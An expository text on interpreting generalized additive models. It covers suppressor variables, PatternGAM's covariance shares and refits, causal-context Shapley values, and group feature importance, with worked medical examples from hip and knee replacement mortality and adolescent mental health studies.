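Another way to test the heart disease model's ranking is to shuffle each feature and measure the fall in AUC. Unlike a comparison with SHAP, this test uses the outcomes, but it doesn't detect suppressors. Shuffling the breakfast values makes the classifier perform worse than one that never used breakfast, so the test marks breakfast as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for shuffling and for tests that blank out features one at a time.

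### The covariance share

Clark and colleagues' method is called PatternGAM. Its starting point is the covariance of each column of the contribution matrix with the whole logit, divided by the variance of the logit:

$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f_j,\ \operatorname{logit})}{\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{logit})}$$

This is the column's covariance share. It adapts an older tool for linear models, the activation pattern, which uses the covariance between the model's output and the raw feature. The shares always add up to 1, because the logit is the sum of the columns plus a constant:

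$$\sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(f_j,\ \operatorname{logit}) = \operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_j f_j,\ \operatorname{logit}\Big) = \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{logit})$$

In the standard example, the score is $y$, with a variance of 1. $y + d$ has a covariance of 1 with $y$, and $-d$ has a covariance of 0, so their shares are 1 and 0. In the glucose example, the column variances are 64.6 for glucose and 16 for breakfast, but the shares are again 1 and 0. Features that reinforce each other divide the credit. In the three-patient example with smoking and age, where a covariance of 0.27 belonged to neither column, smoking gets 48% and age 52%.

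A share can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not an ordinary percentage. It also depends on how the logit is split between features, which can be arbitrary. For the blood test that a database stores twice, the contributions $3x$ and $-2x$ have shares of 3 and −2, while an even split gives each copy a share of one half.

For a classifier, an uninformative feature's share may also differ slightly from zero, because the formula averages logits whereas the outcome depends on probabilities. For example, a model could have an intercept of −3, a feature A that adds 4 to the logit and a feature B that subtracts 1. Suppose half of the patients have B, and A is present in 30% of patients without B and 48.7% of patients with it. The average risk is 25% in both groups, so B has no association with the outcome. But the average logit is −1.80 without B and −2.05 with it, which gives B a share of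 about 2%.

### Refitting one curve at a time

Clark and colleagues point out another difficulty: the scale of a shape function can be arbitrary, which makes its covariance share hard to interpret. PatternGAM therefore takes a further step. For each feature, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from that feature's contribution alone:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = b_j\, f_j(x_j) + d_j$$

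The rescaled curve $b_j f_j(x_j) + d_j$ replaces the original, and its standard deviation measures the feature's importance. If the contribution is unrelated to the outcome, $b_j$ is zero apart from sampling error, and the curve becomes flat. In the glucose example, $b$ is 0 for breakfast and 0.5 for glucose. The slope of the glucose curve falls from 0.4 to 0.2 because a reading is weaker evidence when nobody knows what the patient ate.

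The step is meant to satisfy what Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property, under which a method may assign importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. They consider this condition necessary for most uses of an explanation, though not sufficient. A doctor who checks a model against medical knowledge, or a scientist looking for new risk factors, will assume that an important feature is linked to the disease. Both examples show that column variance fails this condition.

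After the refit, each rescaled curve describes one feature separately, and the curves no longer sum to the model's logit, so the contributions are no longer exact. Like any method that fits features separately, PatternGAM can therefore count the duplicated blood test twice. If the model assigns the whole effect to the first copy, the second copy's contribution is zero for every patient, and it stays zero whatever the value of $b_j$. PatternGAM then also assigns no importance to the second copy, even though it carries the same information as the first.

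### Three roles in the intensive care data

Clark and colleagues pick out features with three different roles in the MIMIC-IV mortality model. The table also shows what each role would look like in the standard example, where the score is exactly $y$.

| Role in the mortality model | Link with death | Example | Column variance | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical suppressor | none, but the model uses the feature | $x_2 = d$ | 4 | 0 |
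| Negative suppressor | some, but the model uses the feature in the opposite direction | $x_2 = d + 0.2y$ | 6.3 | −0.25 |
| Indirect cause | predictive alone, but the model does not use the feature | $x_3 = y$ plus noise | 0 | 0 |

The negative suppressor is the easiest to misread. In the example, $x_2$ rises slightly with $y$, but the best score is $1.25x_1 - 1.25x_2$. Reading the direction of association from the contributions therefore gives the wrong sign, and the large column variance makes the mistake look well supported. The shares, −0.25 for $x_2$ and 1.25 for $x_1$, show the reversal. PatternGAM's refit would make $b_j$ negative and flip the curve.

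An indirect cause acts through another of the model's features. Suppose a chronic disease kills only by damaging the kidneys, and the model has an accurate measure of kidney function. The disease's own contribution can then be zero. A doctor looking for patients at risk would still want to know about the disease, but neither column variance nor the covariance share would reveal it. A fitted curve is seldom exactly flat, so the refit may recover the association by magnifying the small slope that remains. This is fragile, and fitting a separate curve to each feature from scratch would be safer.

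The classical suppressor matters most in practice, because an expert who sees an irrelevant feature ranked high may reject a sound model. Anyone who treats such a feature as a possible cause of death and plans a trial around it also wastes their time.

Clark and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, the reoffending data on which equally accurate additive models disagreed about race. A nonzero curve for race has at least two possible meanings. Race may predict the recorded outcome, or the model may use it to correct another feature. Haufe and colleagues describe the second possibility for hiring. Suppose an aptitude test scores one group five points too low for the same ability. The best model adds the equivalent of five points for that group, so its final score favours neither group. An auditor who removed this contribution because it was nonzero would put the bias back. So an auditor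 can't tell from the size of the curve alone whether a model discriminates, and also has to compare the final scores of equally able people.

### Images with a known answer

Nobody knows the true role of every feature in hospital records, so Clark and colleagues also tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images. In the simplest version, described in *EXACT* (2024), one class of image contains a T-shaped pattern near the top left and the other an L-shaped pattern near the bottom right. Each pattern consists of four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels on a noisy background, and every pixel is a feature. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated. A background pixel next to the T is then a suppressor, because it helps to estimate the noise inside the T.

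The researchers scored each method by how far the importance it assigned would have to move across the image to match the true pattern. PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual way of interpreting additive models.

The benchmark defines the right answer as the pixels linked to the class, which PatternGAM also aims to find. The researchers also designed their version of the score not to penalize missing part of the pattern. This is reasonable for a test of false alarms, but it would not reveal PatternGAM's weakness with flat curves.

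Models with interactions have suppressors too. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) constructs one from two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$. The features are $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and $d$, and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier is

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

Near any particular case, the weight of $x_3$ is proportional to $s_1 - s_2$, so this uninformative feature seems to raise the score in some cases and lower it in others. The paper's method, PatternLocal, gives it zero importance in every case.

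### Why an auditor still needs the suppressor

A suppressor's contribution accurately describes how the model uses that feature. Suppose a hospital installs the glucose classifier, and its software enters 0 for breakfast whenever the field is blank. For a typical patient without diabetes, who has a glucose level of 109 and has eaten 60 units of carbohydrate, the model predicts a risk of less than 0.01%. If the breakfast field is left blank, the predicted risk rises to 47%. The model's heavy reliance on this field shows up in the column variance of 16, but not in the covariance share of 0 or PatternGAM's flat curve.

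Accumulated Local Effects, a family of methods that track how predictions change as a feature moves through its range, fits this purpose better. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) requires an importance measure to use only the fitted model and the distribution of its inputs when the goal is to learn what drives the predictions. By that standard, the measure has to give breakfast some importance, and refitting the curves to the outcome would measure something else.

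Haufe and colleagues accept that people have different questions about a model. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects decisions, and a physician wants to know whether the model relies on a feature with no biological relevance. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single method can serve all three, and that the usual ones serve only the developer. For additive classifiers, this is a reason to report column variances and covariance shares side by side. A feature with a large column variance and a covariance share near zero is probably a suppressor, which is useful for all three to know.

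Association with the outcome is also a limited standard. The pneumonia model's misleading asthma contribution meets it, because asthma was associated with survival in the records. PatternGAM would therefore have no basis for removing it.

Some features matter only in combination. Take two independent coin flips, coded as −1 and 1, and an outcome equal to their product. Neither flip alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that requires each feature to have its own association would classify both as unimportant. Martin and Haufe make this point with features coded as 0 and 1, but it fails for that coding because the product is 1 half the time when the first feature is 1 and never when it is 0. An additive classifier could not learn such a product anyway, but a model with pair terms could, and Clark and colleagues have extended their method to such terms.

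### A high BMI that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe propose using knowledge of causes instead of association. Their main example is another simulated population, in which each additional point of body mass index (BMI) adds 0.1 to the logit of having diabetes. Diabetes raises average blood sugar and current glucose, and so does a high BMI by itself. The classifier uses all three measurements. In its observational Shapley values, a high BMI appeared to lower the risk.

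The formulas of the simulation show where this comes from. The best classifier is again exactly additive, and its BMI curve, up to a constant, is

$$f(\text{BMI}) = 0.1\,\text{BMI} - 0.8\,\text{BMI} - 0.1\,\text{BMI}^2$$

The first term is the real relationship with diabetes. The second corrects the glucose reading for the part that BMI explains, and the third does the same for average blood sugar. Going from a BMI of 25 to 35 changes the curve by $1 - 8 - 60 = -67$. The same increase in BMI raises the two blood measurements, which adds 68 on average to the other columns for people with the same diabetes status. The net change is +1, which matches the first term.

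The BMI column thus has a large negative slope, even though diabetes is more common at higher BMI in this population. It is a negative suppressor of the kind that Clark and colleagues describe in MIMIC-IV. Its variance is about half that of the logit, while its covariance share is roughly −0.12.

In a causal diagram, glucose is a collider because it has two separate causes, BMI and diabetes, which both raise it. Among people with the same high glucose level, a high BMI already explains some of the glucose, so diabetes is less likely. This negative association between BMI and diabetes would not exist if we hadn't fixed glucose. In the breakfast example, breakfast and diabetes are associated only because we fix glucose.

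The causal-context version of Shapley values, cc-Shapley, still averages over the sets $S$ of features that we could already know, but it changes what it means to know $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_j,\ \operatorname{do}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \operatorname{do}(S)\big]$$

The operator $\operatorname{do}(S)$ means that we imagine setting the features in $S$ ourselves, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If someone sets a patient's glucose with an infusion, the reading is no longer evidence about diabetes, and knowing about breakfast no longer helps interpret it. Breakfast therefore has a cc-Shapley value of exactly zero. Glucose keeps its importance, including the extra precision it gains when breakfast is known. For BMI, the cc-Shapley value reduces to the association between BMI alone and diabetes. A BMI of 35 raises the probability of diabetes from the population average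 of 13% to 27%.

Martin and Haufe deliberately keep every kind of association between the outcome and the feature under study, so cc-Shapley does not measure the effect of changing that feature, despite what its name may suggest. Glucose has a large value even though lowering a patient's glucose does not cure diabetes. A different method, do-Shapley, sets the feature under study by hand as well, and it gives zero to both glucose and breakfast because neither causes diabetes in the simulation.

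The method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, and it assumes that no common cause is missing from the diagram. It also needs two newly trained models for every feature and every set $S$. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 possible sets, so the exact calculation is impractical, and Martin and Haufe leave approximations to later work. The values need not add up to the prediction, so they can't serve as a row of a contribution matrix.

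The evidence comes mostly from simulations. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, ordinary regression often changed the coefficient a lot, while the causal version left it unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal diagrams from the data, which is possible for linear systems whose noise is not normally distributed. Their one real dataset measures eight proteins in cells, and biologists had already worked out its causal diagram. High levels of one protein, PKC, go with slightly higher levels of the target protein. The ordinary Shapley values for PKC were mixed or even negative, and cc-Shapley restored the positive sign.

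A diagram for intensive care patients would have to include the doctors' decisions, which depend on the same measurements the model uses. Even a correct diagram would not have changed the sign of the asthma term, because cc-Shapley counts the association between asthma and survival like any other.

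## Adding up the contributions of related features after hip replacement

When several features carry nearly the same information, outcome data determine the sum of their contributions much better than the separate amounts, so it makes sense to report the sum. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2026, accepted by *Scientific Reports*) uses this idea to measure the importance of whole groups of features. In one of its two medical examples, a group of neighbourhood statistics ranks above age, sex and race as a predictor of death after hip replacement.

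### Add first, then take absolute values

The method starts from a contribution matrix with centred columns. For each patient, it adds the entries of all features in the group $G$. It then takes the absolute value of each sum and averages over the $N$ patients:

$$I_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij})\Big|$$

For a group of one feature, the formula gives the mean absolute contribution. It uses only numbers already in the matrix, so analysts don't have to retrain the model. They can choose the groups after training, let them overlap, and include pair terms. They can also replace a group's columns with their sum, which leaves every row total unchanged.

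The order of the steps matters because taking absolute values before adding the contributions gives the sum of the separate importances, which is too large whenever contributions cancel. One example is the blood test that a database stores twice. Suppose half of the patients have a result of 3 and half have a result of 1, so everyone is one unit from the mean. The table shows the centred contributions of the two copies.

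| Split | Patient with 3 | Patient with 1 | Group importance | Sum of separate importances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing | 3 − 2 = 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | 1 | 5 |

The three models make the same predictions, and the group importance is 1 for all of them. Adding up the separate importances makes the opposing split look five times as important as either of the other two. The contributions have to be centred before the group importance is calculated, because otherwise the row sums would be 3 and 1, and the group importance would be 2.

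In the opposing split, the first copy alone has an importance of 3 and both copies together have an importance of 1, so a group can have a lower importance than one of its members. In the preprint, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) suggested using the importance of all features together as a 100% scale, much like explained variance. In the accepted version, they dropped this idea and noted that a smaller group can score higher than the full set. A covariance share can also be larger than the total, but the shares add up to it. The two copies have shares of 3 and −2, which sum to 1.

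### Copies and opposites

The researchers tested the measure with the Explainable Boosting Machine on artificial datasets of a million cases each. The first feature, $x$, was spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the first experiment, the second feature was a copy of $x$, and the outcome was 1 if $x$ plus some noise exceeded 5. The model gave each copy half of the effect, so the group importance was about twice the importance of either copy.

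The result was the same when the second feature was the negated copy, $-x$. The two curves then slope in opposite directions, and someone looking at the plots might expect them to cancel. But a case with a high value of $x$ has a low value of $-x$, so the two entries in its row are equal:

$$f_{-x}(-t) = f_x(t)$$

Contributions cancel when features push the same case in opposite directions. In another experiment, the outcome was 1 if $x$ was larger than an independent feature $z$, so higher values of $x$ raised the logit and higher values of $z$ lowered it. If both curves were straight lines with slopes $a$ and $-a$, each feature would have an importance of $2.5a$, for a sum of $5a$, but the group importance would be only about $3.3a$. In the fitted model, the group importance was also slightly above each feature's and far below their sum.

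The researchers then made $z$ differ from $x$ by at most 2 before rescaling it. The contributions nearly cancelled in most rows, and the group importance fell below that of either feature, approaching zero as the correlation approached 1.

A group can have a low importance because the model missed its signal. Here the importance is near zero even though $x$ and $z$ still determine the outcome completely. In the preprint's supplement, Bosschieter and colleagues let $z$ differ from $x$ by exactly 0.1 in either direction. The curves were almost flat in the middle, probably because the software divides each feature into 256 bins by default. With 4,096 bins, the missing steps reappeared.

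### Deaths after hip replacement

Researchers disagree about how much a patient's race, sex and age matter for surgical outcomes compared with social determinants of health, such as income and education. Bosschieter and colleagues studied planned first-time hip replacements in Pennsylvania between 2012 and 2018. After exclusions for inflammatory arthritis and other reasons, 105,336 patients remained. Roughly 316 of them (0.3%) died within 90 days. An Explainable Boosting Machine predicted these deaths with an AUC of 0.76.

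The records lacked each patient's income and similar details, so the researchers used zip codes to look up census data on the patient's neighbourhood. The group has about ten features:

- the shares of residents who live alone, were born abroad, do not speak English or have no health insurance,
- computer and internet access,
- median household income, education levels and a walkability index.

Each of these neighbourhood features was weak by itself, but as a group they ranked first. The group was about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined. Discharge location, which records, for example, whether a patient went home or to a nursing facility, ranked second. In a ranking of single features, discharge location would have ranked first and the neighbourhood would have looked like a minor influence.

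Mehta, Yiyuan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Community-Level Social Determinants of Health With Patient Race*, report on the same patients for a clinical audience. They also modelled hospital readmission, repeat surgery within a year and length of stay, and found that the neighbourhood features mattered more than race, especially for deaths. The model for repeat surgery had an AUC of only 0.57, so its ranking of features is weak evidence about real patients. In the abstract, they write that they "aggregated" mean absolute scores, which could mean that they added up the features' scores either before or after taking the mean absolute value. If they added them up after, any cancellation between the neighbourhood features would have inflated the group's lead over race.

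A similar study of knee replacements gave a different ranking. Heiting, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes a Community*, studied 215,414 patients from the same Pennsylvania database. The table shows the three most important predictors of each outcome, with their mean absolute scores. The scores for length of stay are not in logit units.

| Outcome | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 90 days | discharge location, 0.31 | neighbourhood, 0.21 | age, 0.21 |
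| Readmission within 90 days | discharge location, 0.16 | other illnesses, 0.14 | age, 0.10 |
| Repeat surgery within a year | other illnesses, 0.18 | neighbourhood, 0.16 | sex, 0.09 |
| Length of stay | other illnesses, 0.12 | neighbourhood, 0.05 | age, 0.02 |

The neighbourhood group outranked race for all four outcomes, as it did for hips, but ranked first for none of them. For deaths, it was level with age alone.

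### Depressive symptoms in teenagers

The other case study uses 1,396 visits by 521 participants aged 12 to 18 in a US study of alcohol and adolescent development. The outcome is negative valence, a summary measure of fear, anxiety, sadness and similar feelings, which was present at 6% of visits. Bosschieter and colleagues divided 154 features into nine groups, one of which contains 23 measurements of brain networks. The model's AUC was 0.874.

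Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine groups scored higher. Life events and trauma was the top group, although only five of its features were among the 20 most important. Many of its features describe closely related kinds of event, such as chronic or non-chronic ones with a good or bad outcome, so each gets a small part of a shared effect. The brain networks ranked seventh among the groups but scored higher than every single feature except emotional stability.

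The researchers compared their ranking with those of three other methods. All four methods ranked life events and personality as the top two, though statistical tests could not determine their order. GroupSHAP, which computes SHAP values for whole groups of features, matched the researchers' ranking most closely and had the same top three.

Much of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, as it did for single features, because the interventional SHAP value of a group equals the row sum in the formula above. The differences further down the ranking, such as the brain networks' fourth place in groupSHAP, probably come from pair terms, sampling or a different output scale. Because of this identity, an additive model doesn't need the general-purpose groupSHAP software, which was usually at least ten times slower than the new measure in the paper's speed comparison.

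A model trained on only the top three groups predicted almost as well as one trained on all nine, but the other six groups had substantial importance in the full model. The preprint states that these six therefore had predictive power of their own, while the accepted version states only that they contribute to the model's output. The later wording is safer, because importance measures how much the model uses a group, not how much accuracy would drop without it.

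### Do larger groups look more important?

Bosschieter and colleagues argue that their measure does not artificially inflate the importance of larger groups, because the curves are centred and the absolute value is taken after summing. They add that including pure-noise features barely changes a group's importance. This is true if the model has learned flat curves for those features.

But the importance of a group still tends to grow with its size. If $k$ uncorrelated columns each have variance $s^2$, their sum has variance $ks^2$, so the typical size of a row sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Ten such columns with normally distributed contributions and an importance of 0.05 each have a group importance of 0.16. Adding the separate importances would give 0.50, so the method removes much, but not all, of the size effect.

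The remaining growth is justified if each feature adds real information, but not if the curves have fitted noise, which is a risk with 316 deaths, or with about 84 positive visits and 154 features. Group size alone doesn't determine the ranking, since the 23 brain measurements came only seventh.

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, name differing group sizes as one of the main difficulties in measuring group importance. Dividing a group's score by its number of features would be a poor correction, since it would halve the importance of the duplicated blood test just because the result was stored twice. A better check would be to retrain the model on shuffled outcomes and see how high the same group scores by chance.

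### Features left outside the group

The group total is stable only if all the correlated features are in the group. If an analyst puts the two copies of the blood test in different groups, the first group's importance is 1, 0.5 or 3, depending on how the classifier splits the weight between the copies.

Au and colleagues simulated this problem with three groups of ten features. Groups 1 and 2 were nearly identical and carried a signal $U$, while group 3 carried an independent signal $V$. The outcome was $2U + V$ plus noise. They trained a support vector machine and measured how much its error rose when they shuffled a group's values and when they refitted the model without that group.

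| Group | Rise in error after shuffling | Rise in error after refitting without the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.01 |

Shuffling makes groups 1 and 2 look more important than group 3, but dropping either of them doesn't make the model worse, because the other replaces it. An additive model that shared the effect evenly would assign a contribution of $U$ to each of groups 1 and 2 and $V$ to group 3. If both signals have variance 1, all three groups have an importance of about 0.80. Only merging groups 1 and 2, which gives an importance of 1.60, shows that $U$ matters twice as much as $V$.

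The hip model's neighbourhood group excludes race, although the two are related because American neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up as well as income. If race and the ten neighbourhood features all carried the same information, the Explainable Boosting Machine would give each about an eleventh of the effect, making the group ten times as important as race. The neighbourhood features do not duplicate race, but part of the eightfold difference in importance may still arise because the group has ten features and race is only one.

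The ratio also doesn't show that any single neighbourhood feature matters more than race. A group's importance cannot exceed the sum of its members' importances, so an eightfold ratio for a group of ten requires only that its members average at least 0.8 times the importance of race.

### Who chooses the groups

How people group the features can change the ranking. In an example with census data on income from InterpretML's software guide *Group Importances*, age is the most important single feature, at 0.85, but a "social" group of marital status, relationship, gender, race and native country scores 1.28 and ranks first.

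Most of the social group's score comes from relationship (0.69) and marital status (0.45). A group of only gender, race and native country could score at most 0.43, about half as much as age. Either group would be a reasonable choice for a report on social factors, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them. The guide also compares the social group with a group of all the remaining terms, which scores higher. For the hip model, comparing all neighbourhood features with all patient-level features would fit the debate about social conditions better than comparing a group of ten features with single features.

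The analyst also has to choose which groups include each pair term. If two features matter only in combination, like the two coin flips in the previous section, both single curves are flat. Bosschieter and colleagues point out that the group of the two features then has an importance of zero unless it includes their pair term. A pair term that joins a neighbourhood feature with age does not clearly belong to one group, and an analyst could put it in either or both.

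The group importance also does not show which feature to act on. In the knee model, the neighbourhood's score of 0.21 for deaths covers income, education, living alone, internet access and more. The group even contains both the share of residents with a computer and the share without one, each practically the negative of the other. Different splits of the 0.21 among these features could predict deaths equally well, and the absolute value removes the direction of the effect. Bosschieter and colleagues also stress that their models are not meant to identify causes. A health department could use the score to decide that neighbourhoods deserve a closer look, but it would need other evidence to choose between helping people who live alone and paying for internet access.
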